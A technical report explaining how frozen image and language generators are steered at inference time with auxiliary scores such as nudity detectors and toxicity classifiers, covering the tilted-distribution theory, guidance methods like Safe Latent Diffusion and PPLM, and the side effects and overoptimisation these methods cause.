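# Steering Frozen Generative Models with Auxiliary Objectives, and the Side Effects

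## What it means to steer a frozen generator

A generative model is a neural network that has learned a probability distribution over data such as text, images or body movements, and can draw new examples from it. Steering a frozen generator means changing which examples it produces without changing its trained weights. The developer adds functions from outside the network, such as a toxicity classifier or a penalty for walking into furniture, and uses their scores during generation to push towards outputs that score well. Each of these functions is called an auxiliary objective, or term for short. Much of the literature classifies this practice as "inference-time alignment", where inference means using a model after training has ended.

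### How the two kinds of generator work

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) writes this as $p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ and calls such models autoregressive. Steering is convenient in these models because the probabilities can be edited before each token is picked, but it is often impossible to tell from half a sentence whether the whole sentence will be offensive.

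A diffusion model turns random noise into an image gradually. During training, developers mix noise into real images at many strengths, and the network learns to remove it. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, so the broad layout appears first and the fine detail last. At each step, the network provides a direction in which to change the noisy array to make it more probable. A flow model instead learns a velocity for every point and moment, and generation follows that velocity from noise to image. In both cases, the network's output also yields a clean estimate, which is a guess at the finished output based on the current noisy sample. The same methods can plan a robot's path or animate a figure by generating positions over time instead of pixels. To steer any of these models, the developer adds another direction at each step.

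Both kinds of generator must be steered before the sample is finished, even though the score applies to the finished sample. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes this difficulty for images.

### Why steer instead of retraining

The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further to build the wanted behaviour into its weights. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that fine-tuning takes data and computing power, can overwrite things the model knew, and requires access to weights, which the makers of proprietary models do not release.

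The cost of fine-tuning is now a weaker reason to steer instead, as the survey acknowledges in a footnote, because newer methods train only a small add-on to the network. Closed weights are also only a partial reason. Methods that intervene during generation often need access to the model's internals, so customers who cannot fine-tune a closed model often cannot use these methods either. They have to rely on prompts or choose among finished outputs. Steering is best suited to cases where one party runs a single set of weights for many purposes.

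Applications that share a model often have different requirements. An anatomy course and a children's drawing app could use the same image model but need opposite settings for nudity. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes fine-tuned models as static, and *T-POP* (2025) says that a single universal model of human preferences serves individual users badly. With steering, the operator can change an objective's weight or drop the objective entirely between requests.

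Legal requirements also change. The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The European Commission announced the political agreement on the wider package in May, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), which left providers less than seven months to prepare. Steering is one possible response, and a provider can apply it to a model already in service.

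A filter, the other familiar response, passes or blocks each output once it is finished. It doesn't change the relative odds of the outputs that pass. If a prompt tends to produce nude figures, a filtered system refuses or makes the user wait while it tries again, whereas steering is supposed to produce a clothed figure on the first attempt. Best-of-n also acts only on finished outputs, drawing n of them and keeping the one with the highest score. This report still counts it as steering because it approximates the same target as methods that change the generation process.

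### The tilted distribution

That target has an exact definition. Write $p(x)$ for the base distribution, the probability that the frozen generator produces output $x$ when nobody steers it. Let $r_1(x), r_2(x), \dots$ be the scores that the terms give to $x$, and let $w_1, w_2, \dots$ be the weights, the numbers that multiply the scores before the developer adds them up. The tilted distribution is

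$$p'(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\Big).$$

The exponential turns the weighted sum into a positive multiplier, large for outputs that score well and small for those that score badly. $Z$ is the average of that multiplier over the base distribution, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. When all weights are zero, $p'$ equals $p$. An output that the generator could never produce has $p(x) = 0$, which stays zero after multiplication, so an exact tilt can only change the relative probabilities of outputs the generator can already produce.

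Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and a perfect classifier scores each toxic reply −1 and every other reply 0. If this score has a weight of 3, steering multiplies the probability of each toxic reply by $e^{-3}$, about 0.05. After renormalising, the toxic share falls from 20% to 1.2%.

How far has the chatbot moved from its old self? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$,

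$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}$ means the average over outputs drawn from $q$. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if $q$ gives probability to anything that $p$ rules out. It is also lopsided: swapping $q$ and $p$ generally changes the answer. For the chatbot it comes to about 0.17 nats.

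A small KL divergence limits how much any property of the output can change, including properties nobody measured. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) cites the standard inequality that the probability of any event can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.17 nats, the probability that a chatbot reply has any given yes-or-no property can have changed by at most about 30 percentage points. This bound is loose, and at 2 nats it reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the change at all.

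The tilted distribution earns its place as the target because it is the best possible compromise between a high score and a small KL divergence. The proof is short, and Lu gives it in full. Call the weighted sum $R(x) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x)$, and look for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[R(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base. Now measure the distance from any candidate $q$ to the tilted distribution $p'$. Substituting the formula for $p'$ into the definition of KL gives

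$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p') = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathbb{E}_{q}[R(x)] + \log Z,$$

and rearranging gives

$$J(q) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p').$$

The term $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q = p'$. So $p'$ is the unique optimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces this result to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975.

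A weight determines how much the average reward must rise to justify moving further from the base distribution. With a single term, dividing $J$ by $w$ gives $\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{w}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, so each additional nat of divergence must raise the average reward by more than $1/w$. At a weight of 3, that is a third of a point. With several terms, doubling every weight halves the gain required per nat, while changing the ratio between two weights changes how large a drop in one score is acceptable for a given gain in the other.

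Lu shows that ordinary conditional generation fits the same formula. If the reward is the log-probability that an image has the label "cat" and the weight is 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the one Bayes' rule gives for images of cats. Classifier guidance, an early way of steering image models, starts from this identity.

Many terms are errors, costs or energies, where lower is better, but the same theory covers them. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) defines its cost as $c(x) = -r(x)$ and minimises the expected cost plus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence. The optimum is proportional to $p(x)\exp(-c(x)/\alpha)$, which is the formula above with the sign of the score reversed and $w = 1/\alpha$. Readers need to check which constant a paper uses, because a large $\alpha$ weakens the steering, whereas a large $w$ strengthens it.

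Fine-tuning often targets the same tilted distribution. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that this distribution is also the solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common way to fine-tune on a reward. Steering and fine-tuning then differ in where the change is made and how easily the operator can undo it. If the target distribution itself disturbs something the developer cares about, fine-tuning the weights to match it will not help.

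### The target is out of reach

Nobody can sample exactly from the tilted distribution in a system of realistic size. For a language model, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing even one token correctly requires a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of these grows exponentially with the remaining length. For a diffusion model, the correct nudge at each step depends on the average of $\exp(R)$ over the finished images that the current noisy array might become. Practical methods replace these quantities with approximations that take less compute.

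A popular way to steer a diffusion model is to add a weighted loss gradient to the network's own direction during sampling. Lai and colleagues found that the deterministic version of this sampler generally misses the tilted distribution, even with a perfect network and exact arithmetic. Unlike an exact tilt, an approximate method can also push samples into regions the generator was not trained on. When a steered model behaves oddly, the cause may be the target distribution or the approximation used to sample from it, and the two need different fixes.

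### Proxies and failures

Khalaf and colleagues separate the proxy reward, the score that a system can compute and optimise, from the true reward, the quality that the score is meant to stand for. The safety properties that recur in this literature show how wide the gap can be:

| Property | Typical proxy | What the proxy can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in text | A classifier's estimate that readers would find the text abusive | Tone, irony, quotation |
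| Nudity in images | A detector for exposed bodies | Whether the person depicted consented |
| Real people's likenesses | Similarity to reference photographs | Anyone without a reference photograph |
| Collisions in planned movement | Overlap between the path and known obstacles | Obstacles absent from the map |

The nudity row matters for the European ban, which depends on consent. No detector can determine consent from the pixels, so a developer who lowers a nudity score suppresses a broader category and relies on the prohibited one shrinking with it. Proxies also tend to get worse as they are optimised harder. With enough optimisation of an imperfect score, the true reward can start to fall while the proxy is still rising, which is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking.

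Steering can fail in different ways that are easy to confuse. In the simplest case, the target property does not improve. For example, text may still be toxic because the weight on the steering term was too small, the sampler was too crude, or the classifier did not detect that kind of abuse. Terms that work alone can also fail when combined. A motion planner with one term for reaching the door and another for keeping clear of the table may settle in a position that achieves neither goal, because the two terms push in opposite directions and cancel.

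The remaining failure can happen even when the output scores well on every term. An unpenalised aspect is a property of the output that no term in the sum measures, and a side effect is a change in an unpenalised aspect caused by steering on other aspects. If 30% of the invented chatbot's replies were jokes, but 60% of its toxic replies were, the same tilt that cut toxicity to 1.2% would also cut jokes to 23%. This drop is a side effect because no term measures humour, and it happens even with a perfect classifier and an exact tilt.

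An aspect of the output is unpenalised if no term in the objective scores it specifically, so adding a humour score would remove humour from this category. Unpenalised aspects still have some protection, because the base distribution favours ordinary outputs and the KL penalty applies to every departure from it. But the penalty depends only on the total departure, regardless of whether the change affects humour, grammar or the skin colour of the people in a picture. Detecting a side effect therefore requires someone to think of the property and measure it separately in steered and unsteered outputs from the same prompts.

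## Gradients of error terms in image generators

The extra direction that steers a diffusion model usually has to come from a model such as a nudity detector, which can only score finished pictures. The standard solution is to have the generator predict the finished picture, score that prediction, and calculate how to change the noisy array so that the prediction scores better.

### One guided step

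Write $x_t$ for the sample at noise level $t$. It is a mixture, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, of a finished image $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and a high $t$ means mostly noise. The network takes in $x_t$ and returns its direction, $s(x_t,t)$, which a line of arithmetic turns into the clean estimate:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, s(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

If the network is accurate, $\hat{x}_0$ is the average of the finished images that $x_t$ might still become, weighted by probability. Early in the run many different images are possible, so the average is blurry.

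The term then scores $\hat{x}_0$. Stable Diffusion, the open image model used in most of the experiments below, generates a compressed array rather than pixels, so a decoder has to expand the estimate into a picture before the term can score it.

Next comes the gradient. The detector, the decoder and the generator are all neural networks, so backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can work out how much the score would change if any single number in $x_t$ changed slightly. In training, such gradients alter the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the sample moves. The developer multiplies the gradient by the term's weight $w$ and adds it to the network's direction:

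$$\tilde{s}(x_t,t) = s(x_t,t) + w\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big).$$

For an error term, the plus becomes a minus. The sampler then takes its usual step with $\tilde{s}$ in place of $s$,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t + b_t^2\,\tilde{s}(x_t,t)}{a_t} + \text{fresh noise},$$

where the noise schedule fixes $a_t$ and $b_t$, and the cycle starts again at the lower noise level. Each further term adds its own weighted gradient.

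Sending a gradient back through the generator takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the network's intermediate results. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that memory use for a batch of four images rose from 8.2 to 45.4 gigabytes, or to 22.8 with numbers stored at half precision.

### The two approximations

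To sample from the tilted distribution exactly, the developer would have to add the gradient of

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,w\, r(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\big],$$

the logarithm of the average multiplier over every finished image that $x_t$ might become. Computing that average would take many complete runs of the sampler at every step. The guided step uses $w\,r(\hat{x}_0)$ instead, which involves two simplifications.

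One approximation is to swap the logarithm and the average, which reduces the expression to the average of $w\,r(x_0)$. Suppose a detector gives −1 to a nude image and 0 to any other, with a weight of 3, and that $x_t$ will end as a nude with probability $\pi$. After the swap, the push away from nudity is equally strong whatever $\pi$ is. The exact push is a third as strong when $\pi$ is 5%, and more than three times as strong when $\pi$ is 95%. So the swap makes steering too strong when a nude is unlikely and too weak when one is almost certain.

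The other simplification is to score the average of the possible images, a single predicted endpoint, instead of averaging their scores. If $x_t$ could equally well become a clothed or an undressed figure, the detector receives a blend of the two, which resembles nothing in its training data. Na and colleagues make both simplifications in one algebraic step. They show that the average score and the score of the average differ by at most $L$ times the mean distance of the possible images from their average, where $L$ is the maximum rate at which the score can change. The bound tightens as the noise decreases and fewer outcomes remain possible.

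The clean estimate is least accurate in the early steps, when the layout of the image is settled, so it is hard to decide when guidance should start. *Fine-tuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (de Lambilly, Baturin and colleagues, 2026) suggests switching guidance off for the first tenth of the run when the early estimates are too noisy. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) argues that guidance has to begin in the earliest, noisiest steps to be effective. Both positions have merit, and some developers now learn the schedule from data instead of choosing it by hand.

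### From trained classifiers to any differentiable score

Dhariwal and Nichol, who introduced classifier guidance in 2021, trained a classifier on noisy images at every noise level, so it could score $x_t$ directly, without the clean estimate. Lai and colleagues list the drawbacks: the extra training takes a lot of compute, heavily corrupted images are hard to classify, and a separately trained classifier may not match what the generator has learned.

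Ho and Salimans removed the classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained one network both with and without the label or caption $c$, by leaving it out at random, and combined the two predictions during sampling:

$$s(x_t) + \omega\,\big[s(x_t, c) - s(x_t)\big].$$

By Bayes' rule, the bracket is the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x_t)$, so the generator acts as its own classifier. An $\omega$ of 1 gives ordinary conditional generation, and larger values make the images follow the caption more closely but reduce variety. In tests on small images, omitting the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well, and omitting it half the time worked worse. Ho and Salimans concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the network's capacity. However, the network can only follow the kinds of condition it saw in training.

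Diffusion posterior sampling, which Chung and colleagues designed in 2022 to restore damaged photographs, brought back external scores. Its reward measures how closely the clean estimate, after the same blur or masking, matches the damaged photograph. The method evaluates the reward only at this single predicted endpoint, and Lai and colleagues note that this is accurate only if the possible finished images are all close together.

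In 2023, Bansal and colleagues extended the idea to any differentiable function and called it universal guidance. According to de Lambilly and colleagues, who adapted the method to crystals, the guided step alone does not give reasonable results. Universal guidance therefore adds two procedures. Backward guidance improves the clean estimate directly by gradient descent, then corrects the network's direction to match. Self-recurrence adds noise back to the sample after a step and repeats the step several times, which gives the generator more chances to make the guided sample consistent with what it has learned.

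In 2024, Ye and colleagues combined these methods in one framework, in which each older method corresponds to a choice of settings. The settings include how often to repeat a step, how many times to refine the clean estimate, and how strongly to push the noisy sample and the clean estimate. *GOOD* (2025) uses the framework to make abnormal images as examples for systems that detect unfamiliar inputs. It adjusts the same strengths that a safety team adjusts. Low strengths give images close to the normal ones, and excessive strengths give unrealistic ones.

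### Safe Latent Diffusion

The standard safety term for image generators steers a generator away from its own response to a text description of unsafe content, so it needs no external detector. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022), the description lists 20 items, including hate, harassment, nudity, weapons and cruelty, and an operator can edit it.

They had found that Stable Diffusion often produced such content when the prompt didn't ask for it. It generated nude images 35% of the time on average across 50 countries, and more than 75% of the time for Japan, when given only a nationality and the word "body".

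At each step, the network predicts the noise in the sample three times: without any text ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_p$), and with the unsafe list ($\epsilon_S$). The difference $\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing$ is the unsafe-concept direction. The sampler then uses

$$\epsilon_\varnothing + g\,\big[\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \mu \odot (\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)\big],$$

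which is classifier-free guidance of strength $g$ with the unsafe direction subtracted. The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in the array has its own multiplier:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\; k\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

(The published equation has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1, which only a minimum gives.)

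The threshold $\lambda$ determines which parts of the image the term can change. Schramowski and colleagues call it the most important parameter and recommend values between 0 and 0.03. They recommend a strength $k$ between 100 and 3,000. At $k = 1{,}000$, a difference of 0.001 between the two predictions is enough to reach the cap, so $\mu$ behaves almost like an on-off mask. In their view, this is why a very large $k$ does not produce the visible artefacts that a very large $g$ does.

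Two more settings control timing. A warm-up period leaves the first steps unsteered, so that the prompt alone determines the composition and the safety term changes only details. Momentum adds a running average of earlier safety pushes to the current one, which speeds up the correction where the pushes keep the same direction. It accumulates during the warm-up, before the safety term is applied. Schramowski and colleagues propose four preset configurations of increasing strength, because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different levels of safety steering.

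Safe Latent Diffusion reports no adverse effect on image quality or on the match with the prompt, but Na and colleagues later measured a small one on 3,000 ordinary captions. The method raised FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 23.22 to 24.32 (lower is better). It also lowered the CLIP score, which rates how well an image fits its caption, from 31.96 to 31.29. Another limitation is that all 20 harms share one direction and one strength, which matters when suppressing one kind of harm encourages another.

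### Modular Energy Steering

Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, return to an external score, but use general-purpose models that others have already trained. The operator supplies a blacklist in words, and the method needs no example images or training.

Tan and colleagues tested two kinds of scorer. The first is CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in a common space, where distance indicates how well they match. They compared the image with 17 nudity-related words and with 100 harmless object names such as "apple" and "bed". The best match in each group contributes most to that group's total, and the score $\ell$ is the difference between the two totals. The second is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. They asked it whether the image contains revealing nudity or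 sexual content, and $\ell$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to that of "No".

Both scorers separate safe from unsafe images early. A celebrity's face is already recognisable in the clean estimate at step 10 of 50.

At each step, the sampler moves as usual and the scorer gives the updated clean estimate a score $\ell$. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts this score into a probability that the image is unsafe. If $p$ is above 0.5, the sampler also mixes in some noise and then moves the sample against the gradient of $\ell$ with strength $10p$.

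Tan and colleagues define their target as a tilted distribution with the energy $\log p$, which, taken literally, multiplies an image's probability by $p^{-\lambda}$. That factor keeps growing as $p$ approaches zero, so without the gate at 0.5 the steering would continue long after the image was safe. The gate also leaves an image that never crosses 0.5 exactly as the unsteered generator would have made it.

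The safety test used four published sets of prompts that researchers had optimised to get past safety measures, some in natural language and some in nonsense strings. A separate nudity detector checked the results. The quality test used images generated from 30,000 everyday captions.

| Generator and scorer | Unsafe, 147 prompts | Unsafe, 79 prompts | Unsafe, 1,000 prompts | Unsafe, 142 prompts | FID | CLIP score |
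|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsteered | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 20.50 | 31.48 |
| with CLIP | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 20.73 | 31.48 |
| with vision-language model | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 21.11 | 31.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, unsteered | 70.1% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 57.0% | 29.04 | 32.01 |
| with CLIP | 22.4% | 21.5% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 56.26 | 31.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, unsteered | 58.5% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 45.8% | 25.60 | 32.15 |
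| with CLIP | 8.2% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 9.9% | 35.28 | 31.53 |

The suppression is large on all three generators, and the judge was a different model from the one used for steering. The exact rates are less certain, because another table in the paper gives 2.5% to 7.7% for the same CLIP model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The FID column is harder to interpret because the everyday captions rarely call for nudity. FID barely changes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but if the gate stays shut for most of these captions, it mainly compares unsteered images with unsteered images. The small change shows that the method mostly leaves harmless requests alone, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the images that the steering did change.

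On Stable Diffusion 3, FID nearly doubles, from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues describe the scores as "slightly degraded", which is hard to accept for an increase of this size. An image that never opens the gate is unchanged, so the increase suggests that the gate opened for many harmless captions, unless the two sets of images differed in some other way. They don't report how often it opened. The CLIP score fell by less than one point, so the images still matched their captions and differed in something the captions do not describe.

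Tan and colleagues also note that steering sometimes adds high-frequency texture (fine-grained patterns) to the image. They suspect the sampler needs extra constraints to stay on its normal path, and leave those to future work.

The choice of scorer also affects image quality, but a larger model is not reliably better. In a smaller test on 1,000 captions, the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the vision-language model all gave an FID of about 75. The 1-billion version gave a much worse FID of 143, although it suppressed nudity about as well as the others. If the test had measured only suppression, the 1-billion version would have seemed like a good way to save compute.

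The same method can block named people. Tan and colleagues report that, with up to 18 of 20 celebrities listed at once, it suppressed those on the list and left the others recognisable. They evaluated the images with another version of CLIP, which may make the same mistakes as the steering model. Steering adds a moderate amount of time. An image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 4.0 seconds unsteered, 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model.

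### Steering the prompt instead of the picture

The gradient doesn't have to act on the sample. Na and colleagues send it to the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator. Their method, Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), computes the clean estimate and its safety score $r$ as before, then adjusts the embedding $c$ by

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t, c)\big)$$

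and lets the generator denoise with the new $c$. The strength is $\rho$, and two other settings determine how low the safety score must fall before the method intervenes and at what share of the steps it may do so. Every change to the image now passes through the generator's own response to text. To first order in $\rho$, Na and colleagues show, this equals a push on the sample that depends on how far the safety score and the generator's own likelihood agree about the change of prompt.

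They compared the two routes in a two-dimensional example where the correct answer is known. When the safety score had the correct shape, pushing the sample directly worked well. They then substituted a score that ranked every point in the same order but rose and fell at different rates. Direct pushing now moved the sample to the wrong place, while STG was affected less. This matters because developers usually check that a detector ranks images correctly, but its gradient also depends on how fast the score changes.

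Na and colleagues tested direct pushing and STG on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same nudity detector. On ordinary captions, direct pushing raised FID from 23.22 to 26.90 and cut the CLIP score from 31.96 to 29.97, while STG gave an FID of 22.00 and a CLIP score of 31.14. On adversarial nudity prompts, the share of images that passed as safe rose from 8% to 79% with a light setting of STG and to 92% with a heavier one, compared with 76% for Safe Latent Diffusion. STG also kept its images closer to the unsteered versions. The researchers judged these results with the same detector they used for steering, which favours any method that directly optimises the detector's score, but they repeated the evaluation with a second classifier.

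The violence tests avoid this problem because CLIP steered the generator and GPT-4o judged the images. On Stable Diffusion 3, the setting with the most frequent interventions raised the share of safe images from 12% to 68%, while FID on 1,000 ordinary captions rose only from 53.70 to 54.91. Tan and colleagues' CLIP steering nearly doubled FID on the same generator. The targets and settings differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that large damage on Stable Diffusion 3 is avoidable.

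### How a score can rise while the content stays the same

A classifier assigns a score to any array of pixel values, but it was trained only on real images, so its scores for other arrays are largely accidental. The gradient points in the direction that raises the score fastest, which is seldom a meaningful edit such as putting clothes on a figure. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and shifting each one invisibly in the direction that raises the score can add up to a large increase while the subject remains the same.

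Guidance can accidentally produce such changes, which researchers call adversarial perturbations when an attacker makes them on purpose. The generator pulls the sample back towards realistic images, but Lee and Lee point out that this pull is weakest at high noise, when guidance also relies on the least accurate estimates of the clean image. If guidance is stronger than this pull, the sample enters regions the generator never learned, which is called off-manifold drift, and the generator's later predictions become unreliable. Tan and colleagues' high-frequency texture seems to be a mild case of this drift.

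The usual evaluation counts an output as a success if a classifier accepts it, so it misses the problem or even rewards it. Lee and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on guidance without extra training and found only two that measured whether the images stayed realistic. Crystals can be checked independently, because physics determines whether a generated structure is stable. De Lambilly and colleagues found cases in which guidance produced many more structures with the requested feature but no more usable candidates after screening.

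### The effect of the prediction target

According to Lee and Lee, how soon this drift begins depends on what the network was trained to predict. Each noisy sample mixes a fraction $a$ of clean image with a fraction $1-a$ of noise. Some networks predict the noise, some predict the velocity (the clean image minus the noise), and some predict the clean image. Guidance needs an estimate of the clean image in every case. Computing it from predicted noise requires subtracting the scaled noise from the sample and dividing by $a$, which multiplies the prediction error by $(1-a)/a$, or 19 when the sample is 5% image. The factor is $1-a$ for a velocity prediction and 1 for a direct prediction.

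These factors explain why noise prediction does badly, but they also imply that velocity prediction should do slightly better than direct prediction. Lee and Lee also argue that noise fills every dimension of the array while realistic images occupy only a small part of it, so the error in predicting noise grows much faster with the size of the array than the error in predicting the image.

To test this, they trained small networks that differed only in what they predicted, using points from two crossing lines embedded in a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93.3% of samples stayed on the lines when the network predicted the data directly, compared with 21.5% when it predicted velocity and 0.5% when it predicted noise.

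They then steered full-size image models towards 143 bird species, using one classifier for guidance and another for evaluation. When the models were equally accurate, at about 26.6%, the FID between guided images and real photographs of the intended species was 32.9 for the model that predicts clean images, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for a noise model. Under stronger guidance, the noise model was more accurate than the clean-image model (29.6% against 26.0%), but its images repeated similar poses against dark backgrounds. The clean-image model missed the intended species more often, but its images were still varied and recognisable as birds. Lee and Lee prefer that kind of failure because a user can try again.

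The differences were smaller in a further test that imposed a painting style. The full-size noise and velocity models share an architecture and training data, so the gap between 38.1 and 34.7 is fairly good evidence that the prediction target matters. The clean-image model is harder to compare with them because it is also larger and works on pixels instead of a compressed array.

Tan and colleagues' results do not fully fit this account. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts noise and Stable Diffusion 3 predicts velocity, so steering should have degraded the newer model less. But at the same strength setting, the newer model's FID nearly doubled while the older model's hardly changed. The gate may have opened more often on the newer model, or something other than the prediction target may matter more in large text-to-image systems.

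## Adding scores and selecting samples in language models

Image guidance moves a sample slightly in a chosen direction, which is impossible with text. A developer can replace the token "idiot" with "friend" but can't move it 1% of the way there, so there is no gradient with respect to the token. A language model also provides no clean estimate of the finished reply, because halfway through a run it has generated only the first half. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) point out in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* that this makes a constraint such as "not toxic" hard to judge from a prefix, the part generated so far.

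Developers have three ways around these obstacles. They can apply gradients to the continuous numbers inside the network, edit the probabilities of the next token, or generate several complete texts and keep one.

### Gradients on hidden states

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, applied gradients to the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their method, PPLM, uses the fact that a language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on them when it predicts the next one. These results, $H$, are ordinary real numbers, so they have gradients. For each new token, PPLM works as follows:

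1. The model reads the text so far and predicts the next token.
2. An attribute model scores the prediction. For a topic, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the prediction gives to a list of topic words. For sentiment or toxicity, it comes from a single-layer classifier.
3. Backpropagation computes how the score depends on $H$, and PPLM shifts $H$ in the direction that raises it. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
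4. The model predicts again from the shifted $H$, and the sampler draws a token.

If $a$ is the wanted attribute, each shift is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ controls how much the size of the gradient matters. The classifier needs to see a next token before the sampler has drawn one, so PPLM gives it the average of all the candidates, weighted by probability. This is the text version of scoring a blend of possible images.

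These steps alone soon produce nonsense that scores well, so PPLM adds two corrections. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the shifted and original next-token predictions, included in the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The second is to sample from a distribution proportional to $\tilde p^{\,g}\, p^{\,1-g}$, where $p$ is the original prediction, $\tilde p$ is the shifted one, and $g$ is between 0.8 and 0.95. This lowers the probability of tokens that the shift made more likely but that were nearly impossible under $p$.

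Dathathri and colleagues compared steering with gradients to selection, which generates several complete samples and keeps the one the attribute model scores highest. People judged whether each text had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency | Intended sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
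| Unsteered, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradients, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For sentiment, selection alone worked as well as gradients and didn't reduce fluency, whereas gradients lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Selection hardly helped with topics, because it can only choose from what the model already generates. GPT-2 often produces a negative sentence by chance but seldom switches to space travel in the middle of a sentence about potatoes.

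PPLM also reduced the toxic share of outputs from 63.6% to 4.6% on adversarial prompts, which other researchers had optimised to provoke racist text. Results on ordinary prompts were mixed. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% after the prompt "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks". The rise may be noise, but it does not support the claim that the method works well on ordinary prompts.

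### Relaxed tokens

PPLM still commits to one token at a time. Energy-based samplers revise the whole text at once, much as a diffusion model revises a whole image. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, replace each token with a soft token, a list of numbers with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. They define an energy $E = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i$, where each $f_i$ is a term, $\lambda_i$ is its weight, and one of the terms measures fluency according to the frozen model. The sampler then repeats

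$$\tilde{y} \leftarrow \tilde{y} - \eta\, \nabla E(\tilde{y}) + \text{noise}$$

on the whole soft text $\tilde{y}$. This procedure, Langevin dynamics, converges to samples from a distribution proportional to $e^{-E}$ if the noise and the step size $\eta$ shrink at the right rate.

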